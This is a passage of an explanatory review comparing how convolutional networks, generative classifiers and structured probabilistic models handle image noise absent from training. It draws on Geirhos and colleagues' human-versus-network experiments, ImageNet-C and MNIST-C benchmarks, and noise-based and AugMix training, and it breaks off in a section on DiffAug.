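# How convolutional networks, generative models and structured probabilistic models cope with noise they were not trained on

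## What is being compared, and what counts as unseen noise?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "7" for a handwritten digit or "chair" for a photograph. It learns from a large set of labelled pictures, and researchers usually test it on new pictures from the same source. Pictures in everyday use are often worse because of grain from poor light, dead pixels, blur, rain on the lens or an object in the way. A classifier's robustness is its ability to stay accurate on these pictures.

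Accuracy can fall sharply under unseen noise, meaning corruption of a type absent from the training images. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network, the standard neural network for images in the 2010s, on one kind of pixel noise. Its accuracy was at chance level on another kind that looks much the same to people. Other models start from a description of how images are produced, and several groups have reported that some of these lose less accuracy. Whether that holds depends on what the two kinds of model compute and on what makes a noise new to them.

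### Two ways to label an image

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers. The first layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At each position a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products, so its output is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The network then sets negative outputs to zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU) and often keeps only the largest output in each neighbourhood (max pooling). Later layers do the same to the results of earlier ones. At the top stands one score s for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

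p(y|x) = exp(s_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

A convolutional network maps an image x to a label y in a single forward pass. It is a discriminative classifier because training only raises p(y|x), the probability it assigns to the correct label given the image. It does not estimate how likely the image itself is, and its label probabilities sum to one however unusual the image is.

A generative classifier learns p(x|y) instead: how likely class y is to produce exactly this image. It gives each class the score log p(x|y) + log p(y), where p(y) is how common the class is, and picks the highest. Bayes' rule connects the two:

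log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The last term is the same for every class, so the class that maximises one side also maximises the other. Suppose 3s and 8s are equally common, and some image has probability 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ as a 3 and 6 × 10⁻⁹⁰ as an 8. The generative classifier picks 8. An exact discriminative classifier gives 8 a probability of 75% and also picks it, but the 75% doesn't show how small both numbers were. When both models are exact and the test images come from the same source as the training images, they always pick the same class, and no classifier can be more accurate on average.

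Unseen noise removes that guarantee. An exact model of clean digits gives a digit covered in white specks a probability of zero, or close to it, under all ten classes, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero or one tiny number by another. The training data no longer determine the answer, and each classifier's output depends on the particular assumptions in its design. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term for this, covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images changes but the right label for any given image does not.

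The families overlap more than their names suggest. *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016) derives a convolutional network from a generative model. In that model, an image patch is a template μ, which depends on the class and on nuisances such as position, multiplied by a switch a that is on (1) or off (0), plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on every pixel. Up to terms that are the same for every class, the log-probability of the patch is a(w·x + b), with w = μ/σ² and b = −‖μ‖²/2σ². Maximizing over a gives the ReLU, maximizing over position gives max pooling, and using the same template everywhere gives the convolution. The paper then applies what it calls a discriminative relaxation, which drops the equations that tie w and b to μ and σ and lets training set w and b freely. The resulting network can compensate where the data break the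 model's assumptions, but it no longer has a separate parameter for the noise level σ.

Discriminative models are also easier to train. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* gives this as the reason they scale more easily to complex vision. This difference also helps explain why much of the evidence for generative classifiers comes from small images of digits.

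### Latent variables, autoencoders and structured models

Nobody can write down p(x|y) for a digit directly, since even a small image has hundreds of pixels that depend on one another. Generative models get round this with latent variables z, unobserved quantities such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes. Given z, the image is easy to describe, and the model recovers p(x|y) by adding up over all the values z could take:

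p(x|y) = ∫ p(x|z, y) p(z) dz

That integral is usually too large to compute. A variational autoencoder (VAE) approximates it with two neural networks. The decoder turns latent variables into an image and so defines p(x|z). The encoder runs the other way and outputs q(z|x), an estimate of which latent values lie behind the image. Together they give the evidence lower bound, a computable quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability:

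log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right measures how well the decoder reproduces the image from the encoder's estimates. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes estimates that stray from the model's prior distribution over z. Training raises the bound. To make a classifier, one can train a VAE for each class, compute each VAE's bound for a new image, and use that bound in place of log p(x|y).

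The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), which measures the encoder's error and can differ from class to class. The encoder is itself a feedforward network, so if it was trained only on clean images, it may infer z poorly from a noisy one even when the decoder is accurate.

Training determines what each latent variable in a VAE represents, whereas a structured probabilistic model has much of this fixed in advance. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) want such a model to compose scenes from parts, keep an object's shape separate from its surface appearance, and build larger parts from smaller ones in layers. Their example is the recursive cortical network (RCN), which the company Vicarious published in 2017. Vicarious contrasts it with most convolutional networks and VAEs, which model the image as a whole and assume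 very little about objects.

*A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025), a later account of RCN, describes the explicit dependencies. Each contour feature is a variable that is on or off, and a pixel tends to be on if any feature that covers it is on. Surfaces vary smoothly except where a contour interrupts them. RCN recognises an object by passing messages between these variables to find, approximately, the joint setting that best explains the image. It therefore scores an interpretation by its single best z, whereas a VAE approximates the sum over all z.

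### The noises

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and clip() sets any value outside that range to the nearer endpoint. For the structured noises, a mask m equals 1 on affected pixels and 0 elsewhere.

| Noise | New value of a pixel x |
| --- | --- |
| Additive uniform | clip(x + u), with u equally likely to be anything from −w to w |
| Additive Gaussian | clip(x + δ), with δ from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ |
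| Salt-and-pepper | x with probability 1 − p; otherwise 0 or 1 |
| Border, block or line | (1 − m)x + mv, where m marks a frame, a rectangle or a stroke and v is its shade |
| Deletion | the same, with v equal to the background |

The structured noises date back at least to *Deep networks for robust visual recognition* (Tang and Eliasmith, 2010), which added white borders, randomly sized and placed rectangles, and crossed lines to handwritten digits. A border can leave the digit untouched. Deleting part of an object poses a different problem from putting a visible block in front of it, because the deletion leaves nothing visible in place of the missing part.

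Two of these types of noise affect a fairly bright pixel, x = 0.8, differently. Geirhos and colleagues first reduced every image to 30% contrast, replacing x by 0.3x + 0.35, so the pixel starts at 0.59. Uniform noise with w = 0.35 moves it to somewhere between 0.24 and 0.94. Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 20% leaves it at 0.59 four times in five and otherwise changes it to 0 or 1. The typical (root-mean-square) displacement is nearly the same, 0.20 for uniform noise and 0.23 for salt-and-pepper if black and white are equally likely, but uniform noise spreads it over almost every pixel, while salt-and-pepper concentrates it in about a fifth of them.

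At high levels, uniform noise starts to resemble salt-and-pepper noise because it also turns some pixels pure black or white. With w = 0.6, the same pixel could take any value from −0.01 to 1.19 before clipping, and about 17% of draws are clipped to black or white. Geirhos and colleagues counted 17.2% over all pixels in their images.

### New type, higher level, or attack

If a network is trained on images with specks on 10% of pixels and tested on images with specks on 50%, the test measures how it handles a higher level of a familiar noise, rather than unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues separated level from type by drawing their training levels from the same list they tested on, so when performance collapses from one noise to another in their experiments, the change in type is the cause.

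Noise levels still matter when one paper seems to contradict another. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got better results from training on noise than Geirhos and colleagues did in 2018, and they remark that the 2018 experiments used vastly higher severities. The figures support this. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted photographs, has σ between 0.08 and 0.38 at full contrast. Geirhos and colleagues used uniform noise with w = 0.35 on images at 30% contrast, which is equivalent to σ = 0.67 at full contrast, and they also tested two stronger levels.

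Some unseen noise types are more like the training noise than others. Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise it takes to make a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, misclassify an image. The median size was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. The two are nearly equivalent for that network, so if a model trained on Gaussian noise withstands uniform noise, that is weaker evidence of robustness to unseen noise than if it also withstands salt-and-pepper noise, blocks or lines.

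Adversarial perturbations are a separate matter. An attacker searches for a small change δ that makes this classifier err on this image, so chance has little to do with it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast into two formulas. For a classifier f and a set C of corruptions c, corruption robustness is an average:

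E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Adversarial robustness is a worst case over all changes smaller than a budget b:

min_{‖δ‖<b} P( f(x + δ) = y )

Success or failure against adversarial attacks is poor evidence of how a network will handle unseen noise. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested three networks trained against adversarial perturbations. On corrupted digits, these averaged 79% to 81% accuracy, while an ordinary network averaged 91%. Rusak and colleagues found the same on photographs, where adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 29.1%. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich report that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already broken, made a network's answers much steadier under mild everyday perturbations.

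### The test sets and their scores

MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. With ten classes, guessing scores about 10%. MNIST-C applies fifteen corruptions to the test images, each at one severity:

- shot noise (the grain of low light) and impulse noise (salt-and-pepper)
- glass blur and motion blur
- shear, scaling, rotation and translation
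- brightness, fog and an inverted stripe down the middle
- spatter, a dotted line and a zigzag
- Canny edges, which replace the digit with the output of an edge detector

Mu and Gilmer picked these corruptions from 31 candidates, looking for ones that lower accuracy, leave the digit legible, could plausibly occur and do not duplicate each other.

Only two of MNIST-C's fifteen corruptions, shot noise and impulse noise, are noise in the narrow sense. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network classified 99.22% of clean digits correctly and averaged 91.21% on the benchmark, a mean that counts the clean images as a sixteenth condition. Over the corruptions alone, the mean is 90.7%. The network scored 98.26% on shot noise and 95.20% on impulse noise, while more than half of its errors on corrupted digits came from translation and Canny edges. A model's MNIST-C score can therefore rise or fall a great deal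 without any change in how the model handles noise. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name "MNIST-C" for a different set, with ImageNet-C's corruptions at five severities, and scores on the two are not comparable.

ImageNet-C applies the same idea as MNIST-C to photographs instead of digits. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and applied fifteen corruptions at five severities each, making 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these fifteen, but they allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and supply four extra corruptions for tuning.

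The simplest summary is mean accuracy. Many papers instead report the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's error on each corruption, summed over severities, by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and averages the fifteen ratios. Relative mCE first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the error that corruption adds. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. AlexNet scores 100% on both by definition, while ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs mainly because it makes fewer errors on photographs in general.

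Ratios also magnify corruptions on which the baseline loses little accuracy. On MNIST-C, where Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network is the baseline, one of the adversarially trained networks has a relative mCE of 497%. Nearly half of that comes from brightness, on which the baseline loses 1.9 points and the other network 67.9. Plain averages can hide poor accuracy on noise. Rusak and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 has 39.2% accuracy on all of ImageNet-C and 42.3% without the noise group, which implies only about 27% on the noises themselves. Small differences between papers deserve little weight because groups have processed the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes.

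Whether a corruption is unseen depends on the training set as much as on the test. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are mostly new to a network trained on ImageNet alone, but not to models trained on images scraped from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression. They replaced the old corruptions with six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of other pictures and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Models whose scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C scored very differently from one another on these. A web-trained model's high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect similar noise in its training data.

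## How badly do convolutional networks fail on noise they were not trained on?

Between 2016 and 2018, two research groups compared convolutional networks with people on noisy photographs, and a third built ImageNet-C. The groups tested networks from 2012 to 2015, and newer training methods have since reduced the failure they found.

### Networks trained only on clean photographs

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four networks on photographs degraded by blur, noise, reduced contrast, JPEG compression or JPEG2000 compression. They found that blur and noise harmed performance most. This alone doesn't show a weakness in the networks, because noise destroys information and a badly degraded picture may be unrecognisable to anyone. Researchers therefore needed to compare the networks with people looking at similar pictures.

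Geirhos and colleagues compared people in a laboratory with three networks already trained on ImageNet (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet), using pictures degraded in the same ways. They grouped some of ImageNet's fine-grained classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and bottle. In each human trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, a mask of random noise replaced it for another 200, and the observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Twelve experiments, with three to six observers each, produced 82,880 trials.

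Each experiment used a different manipulation, and the gap between people and networks varied:

- **About equal:** conversion to greyscale, and replacement of each colour by its opposite.
- **People slightly better:** low contrast, phase noise (which randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up an image) and power equalisation (which gives every picture the same mix of coarse and fine detail).
- **People much better:** uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), rotation, and three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which scrambles a picture by displacing its parts.

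The best figures for uniform noise come from an earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017). It tested five people and three networks on greyscale pictures at 30% contrast, with uniform noise of varying width w.

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at w = 0.1 | w at which accuracy is about 46% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
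| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people on the noise-free pictures. At a noise width of w = 0.1, accuracy had fallen by about 5 points for people and by 46 to 51 points for the networks. The noise had to be 3.5 to 6 times as wide to bring people down to the networks' level. Each human figure is based on 800 answers, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

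Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative corruption robustness from AlexNet to ResNet, meaning that the more accurate networks still lost about as much accuracy when images were corrupted. An invented example shows how ResNet could nevertheless get better overall scores. Suppose an old network misclassifies 40% of clean photographs and 80% of noisy ones, and a new network misclassifies 25% and 66%. Under the definitions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, the new network's corruption error is 66/80, or 83%, which is better than the old network's 100%. But noise adds 41 points of error to the new network and 40 to the old one, so the new network's relative corruption error is 41/40, or 103%. ResNet-50's ImageNet-C scores follow the same pattern, but they average over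 blur, weather and compression as well as noise, so they are weaker evidence about noise in particular than the laboratory figures.

### One answer for almost every picture

Under strong noise, the networks tended to give pictures the same one or two labels. At w = 0.35, Geirhos and colleagues found that AlexNet labelled 92% of pictures "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 also labelled almost everything "bottle" under strong uniform noise, but it favoured "dog" and "bird" under phase noise. People kept using all 16 categories, even when they were often wrong.

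The two papers measure this with the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of answers that go to category i. H is 4 bits when the answers are spread evenly over 16 categories and 0 when they are all the same. AlexNet answered "bottle" 92% of the time, so its H was at most about 0.7 bits.

The categories the networks chose most often varied by network and by distortion, and did not match how common the classes are in ImageNet. The networks were therefore not defaulting to the most common class, which would be the sensible guess with no information.

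Part of the bias may come from the scoring. To turn a network's 1,000 ImageNet probabilities into 16, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the classes in each category. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so if noise flattens the probabilities, "dog" gets the largest sum. They later showed that averaging within each category is the correct method. For a ResNet-50, averaging raised accuracy by up to 10 points in some conditions and lowered it by up to 4 in others. Summing might explain some of VGG-16's "dog" answers, but it explains "bottle" poorly, and a 10-point gain would not close the gap with people at w = 0.1.

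A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues proposed another correction, which divides a network's class scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. This makes the probabilities more even, so answers drawn at random from them are more varied. The paper tested this on a ResNet-50. At w = 0.1, a temperature high enough to match the entropy of people's answers reduced the network's accuracy to below 10%, while people scored 75%. The correction made the network's answers more random without recovering correct answers that the bias had hidden.

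The networks' confidence was not a reliable warning either. Their uncertainty mostly rose as pictures got worse, but Geirhos and colleagues found that all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher distortion levels under uniform noise and eidolon distortions.

### Training on noise

These comparisons were between people and networks trained only on ordinary photographs. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, called this unfair because people may have seen distorted pictures before. The obvious remedy is to train the networks on noise too.

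Dodge and Karam twice compared people with networks that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on distorted images. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they asked 15 people recruited online to name ten breeds of dog in pictures with Gaussian noise or blur, with no time limit. The networks had 250 training pictures. Fine-tuning on the same kind of distortion raised their accuracy, but people still did much better. The other experiment used easier categories, eight people and a display time of 100 milliseconds. The fine-tuned networks came close to people at most levels of distortion but fell behind at the strongest.

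The procedure in both experiments probably inflated people's scores. An observer first saw each picture at its most distorted and got a less distorted version only after a wrong answer, and a correct answer also counted for every lower level of distortion. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds at each level would be credited with 41% of pictures by the fifth level, while a network that always gave the same breed would stay at 10%. At high distortion, the networks without fine-tuning put most pictures into one or two breeds. People could also infer that their earlier answer was wrong when a picture came back.

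Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, using a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures, and the same distortion levels as in the test. They trained each of nine networks on one kind of image. The table gives their accuracy at one intermediate level of each distortion.

| Test pictures | People | Network trained on clean colour photographs | Network trained on this kind of picture |
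| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 88.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Greyscale | 86.6% | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| 5% contrast | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| High-pass | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Phase noise | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| Uniform noise, w = 0.35 | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 20% | not measured | 6.1% | 79.4% |

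The specialised networks beat people in every condition where people were also tested, by 35 points on uniform noise. So the noisy pictures still hold enough information to identify most of the objects, and an ordinary convolutional network can learn to use it. Networks trained on clean pictures scored no better than chance (6.25%) on the same noisy pictures.

### Transfer from one noise to another

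Training on uniform noise also did not help with salt-and-pepper noise, or vice versa, although at these levels the two change pixels by nearly the same typical amount.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on uniform noise | Accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform noise | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Both noises | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| All kinds except salt-and-pepper | 71.5% | 13.6% |
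| All kinds except uniform noise | 11.0% | 78.6% |

A network trained on both noises handled both well, so the two do not require incompatible solutions. Variety in the training pictures helped only a little. Networks trained on eight of the nine kinds of picture, with one of the two noises left out, scored 11.0% and 13.6% on the missing noise.

Doubling the training time on uniform noise raised accuracy on that noise from 80.3% to 89.8% but left accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise at 6.2%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise together with each of the other kinds of image. These networks scored between 5.4% and 6.3% on salt-and-pepper noise, unless they had been trained on it.

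Other pairs of distortions gave mixed results. The network trained on blur scored 46.6% on phase noise, twice as much as the network trained on clean photographs, and 39.8% on low-contrast pictures, three times as much. But training on rotated pictures cut accuracy on blur from 21.1% to 8.3%. The network trained on uniform noise scored only 8.1% on clean colour photographs. The noise-free pictures in its training were greyscale and at 30% contrast, so a return to full contrast and colour was enough to make it fail. A change of contrast can't explain the failure to generalise from one noise to the other, because Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast equally for both.

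Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, reported that fine-tuned networks do poorly on distortions absent from their training. They proposed combining several networks, each an expert on one distortion, with another network that sets each expert's weight. This suits a known list of distortions, but there may be no good expert for a noise that none of them has trained on.

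A reviewer of Geirhos and colleagues' paper found the overall result unsurprising, because networks should be expected to do badly on data unlike their training data, but was surprised by how well they coped with greyscale. The network trained only on colour photographs scored 87.8% on greyscale ones. The reviewer's general expectation therefore doesn't predict which changes a network will handle well, or that training on one noise would be nearly useless against another that changes pixel values by about as much.

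These tests used much stronger noise than ImageNet-C does. The near-chance scores are best read as applying to noise strong enough to halve people's accuracy, and a network may transfer better when the noise is mild.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

The networks pass information forward once, from the pixels to the answer, while the brain also has many feedback connections. Showing each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, reduces this difference by leaving little time for feedback to improve recognition. This can't rule feedback out, and Geirhos and colleagues say only that it minimises the influence of feedback as far as such an experiment can.

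The time limit also lowers people's scores. So does showing the noise levels in random order, as Geirhos and colleagues mention in the 2017 paper. People still did better than the networks on unseen noise, which strengthens that result. But the claim that specialised networks are better than people is weaker, because those people had only a fifth of a second to look. In the dog-breed experiment, people with unlimited time beat fine-tuned networks, but this isn't conclusive because the networks had only 25 training pictures per breed.

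There is no human data for salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues expected people to do about as well on it as on uniform noise, but they based this on an informal comparison of the pictures. The specialised network scored 79.4%, so the pictures are recognisable in principle, but this doesn't show that a person could recognise them in 200 milliseconds. On uniform noise, people scored 45.6%, and the network that had trained on every other kind of picture scored 11.0%.

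It is harder to say whether uniform noise was new to the people. Anyone who has watched a badly tuned television has seen something like it, and Dodge and Karam acknowledge that their participants had prior experience of noisy and blurred images. The observers in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments also had about ten minutes of practice, in which they were shown the right answer after a mistake. If the practice pictures were noisy, the observers had a little training on the noise itself.

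Geirhos and colleagues reply by pointing to the eidolon distortions, which hardly anyone will have seen outside a laboratory. At an intermediate strength, people recognised 75.3% of these pictures, while the three networks averaged 38.3%. This is good evidence that people can cope with at least one unfamiliar distortion, but it doesn't show how much of their lead on uniform noise comes from experience. In the 2018 paper, they also say that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

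Comparing networks with each other avoids the problem of human experience, because the researchers knew exactly which pictures each network had trained on. The same ResNet-50 design reached 80.3% on uniform noise after training on it and 11.0% after training on everything else.

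## Can training make a convolutional network withstand noise it has not seen?

In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on uniform noise did no better than chance on salt-and-pepper noise. Two years later, Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C's salt-and-pepper noise from 24% to 57%. Accuracy also rose, though by less, on most of the blurs, weather effects and digital distortions. These gains are the best evidence that convolutional networks can generalise from one noise to another.

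### Training on Gaussian noise

Rusak and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify clean ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned it. They left half of each batch of training pictures clean and added noise to the other half. For the noisy half, training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

E_{(x,y)} E_{δ∼N(0,σ²)} [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ]

Here f_θ is the network, δ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise for each picture, and the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Other groups had already tried training with Gaussian noise, with mixed results. Rusak and colleagues tuned the noise level σ and found that the best value was about 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ stops at 0.38.

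Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions, so a network trained on it has an unfair advantage on the full benchmark. Rusak and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy on the benchmark without its three noise corruptions. They trained another network on speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels and isn't among the fifteen.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Twelve other corruptions | All fifteen |
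| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean pictures only | 29% | 27% | 24% | 42.3% | 39.2% |
| Speckle noise | 55% | 58% | 49% | about 45% | 46.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 58% | 59% | 57% | 47.1% | 49.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 67% | 65% | 64% | 45.2% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 65% | 66% | 64% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial noise with local patterns, plus stylised pictures | 62% | 61% | 60% | 50.6% | 52.6% |

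The speckle network gives the fairest test of transfer between noises, because it was trained on none of the three test noises. Shot noise is similar to speckle, so the gain on impulse noise, from 24% to 49%, is better evidence of transfer than the gain on shot noise.

Gaussian training had mixed effects outside the noise group. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. It didn't change on low contrast, and it fell from 46% to 44% on fog. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

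### Training on the noise that hurts most

Gaussian noise is only one way to disturb pixels independently of each other. In adversarial noise training, a second, much smaller network searches for the distribution of noise that does the most damage. This generator has just 983 adjustable weights, compared with about 25 million in the ResNet-50. It takes Gaussian noise as its input and transforms every pixel's noise by the same rule, without reference to neighbouring pixels. Its output is rescaled noise δ of a fixed total size ε. The classifier and the generator, whose weights are φ, then pull the same loss in opposite directions:

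min_θ max_φ E_{(x,y)} E_{δ∼p_φ} [ L( f_θ(clip(x + δ)), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ = ε

Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, the generator never designs a perturbation for a particular picture. It learns a distribution, and each picture gets a random draw from it. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with a classifier trained on clean pictures and a generator whose output is Gaussian.
2. Update the generator to raise the classifier's loss.
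3. Update the classifier on batches with 50% clean pictures, 30% with noise from the current generator and 20% with noise from earlier, saved generators.
4. Every third of a pass through the training set, discard the generator and train a new one from scratch against the current classifier.

The saved generators keep the classifier from losing its resistance to earlier noises. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 51.1% with them and 48.9% without. Replacing the generator, which Rusak and colleagues call crucial, stops it from settling on one kind of noise.

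Adversarial noise training made the network much more tolerant of noise in general. The median amount of uniform noise needed to cause a mistake rose from 39.1 to 74.9 after Gaussian training and to 137.0 after adversarial noise training. On the twelve other corruptions, adversarial noise beat well-tuned Gaussian noise by only 0.6 points. A variant of the generator that can produce patterns up to three pixels across did better on snow, which looks a little like those patterns. The best overall result came from combining this variant with photographs repainted in the styles of artworks.

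On MNIST-C, both kinds of noise training raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%, but very little of that gain came from the noise corruptions. Without noise training, the network already scored 98% on shot noise and 96% on impulse noise, and training raised both to 99%. Excluding these two corruptions, the average rose from about 85% to 91%, and roughly half of that improvement came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. The starting point was also low, since Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network averaged 90.7% over the same fifteen corruptions without noise training. Compared with that good baseline, 92.4% is a modest improvement, but it is still useful for comparison with the MNIST-C scores of classifiers built from variational autoencoders.

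### Why the 2018 failure can also be right

The two results come from tests of very different difficulty. On ImageNet-C's impulse noise, the clean-trained ResNet-50 still had 24% accuracy, where guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. On the much stronger salt-and-pepper noise in the 2018 test, a clean-trained network was at chance. Training on a different noise could therefore extend an existing ability to recognise objects in the first test, but there was no such ability to extend in the second.

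*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports a closer match to the 2018 pairing. Training one of its comparison networks on pictures with uniform noise in randomly chosen patches cut the network's error on ImageNet-C's impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise from 82% of AlexNet's error to 70%. So training with uniform noise can help with salt-and-pepper noise when the test is mild and part of every training picture stays clean.

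The training procedure also matters. Geirhos and colleagues trained from random weights on about a fifth of ImageNet, whereas Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a network that already recognised clean photographs. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained with Gaussian noise from scratch. They also compared their method with that of Ford and colleagues, who had trained an InceptionV3 (another convolutional network) from scratch with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. That network's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. With fine-tuning, a fixed σ of 0.4 and half of each batch clean, the accuracy of the same architecture rose from 42.0% to 60.8%. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the clean pictures and how much from the pretraining.

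Clipping may also explain part of the difference. With σ = 0.5, about a third of the noise samples turn a mid-grey pixel fully black or white, so strong Gaussian noise contains something like salt-and-pepper noise. The uniform noise used in 2018 clipped mid-grey pixels only at its higher levels, but the networks trained on those levels too and still failed.

Rusak and colleagues did not test their networks at the 2018 strengths. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested networks at those strengths, using the 2018 pictures. Three versions of SimCLR, a method for training a ResNet-50 without labels, did far better on uniform noise than other networks trained without labels. Their training pictures had random crops, colour changes and blur, but no noise. Networks trained with labels on the same distortions did just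 as well, so the improvement came from the distortions. Networks can therefore become better at handling strong noise without training on it, although these results don't include salt-and-pepper noise.

### Remedies that leave noise out of training

AugMix itself relies on variety. It runs each training picture through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotation or reducing the number of grey levels, and blends the three results with random weights. It then blends that mixture with the original. For each picture the network receives the original and two such blends, and training minimises

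L(p_orig, y) + λ JS(p_orig ; p_mix1 ; p_mix2)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures how far the three sets of label probabilities lie from their average, so the second term penalises the network for changing its prediction when the picture changes superficially. Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including all noise and blur. Mean corruption error fell from 80.6% to 68.4%, and the errors on the three noises fell by 14 or 15 points each. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, AugMix reached 50.4% accuracy on the twelve corruptions other than noise, better than any training on noise alone, but only about 40% on the three noises.

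On CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted small colour photographs, using one random chain per picture cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. The full method reduced it to 11.2%.

Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, make training pictures with a diffusion model. They add a random amount of Gaussian noise to a photograph and apply a single denoising step:

x̂ = x + σ² s(x)

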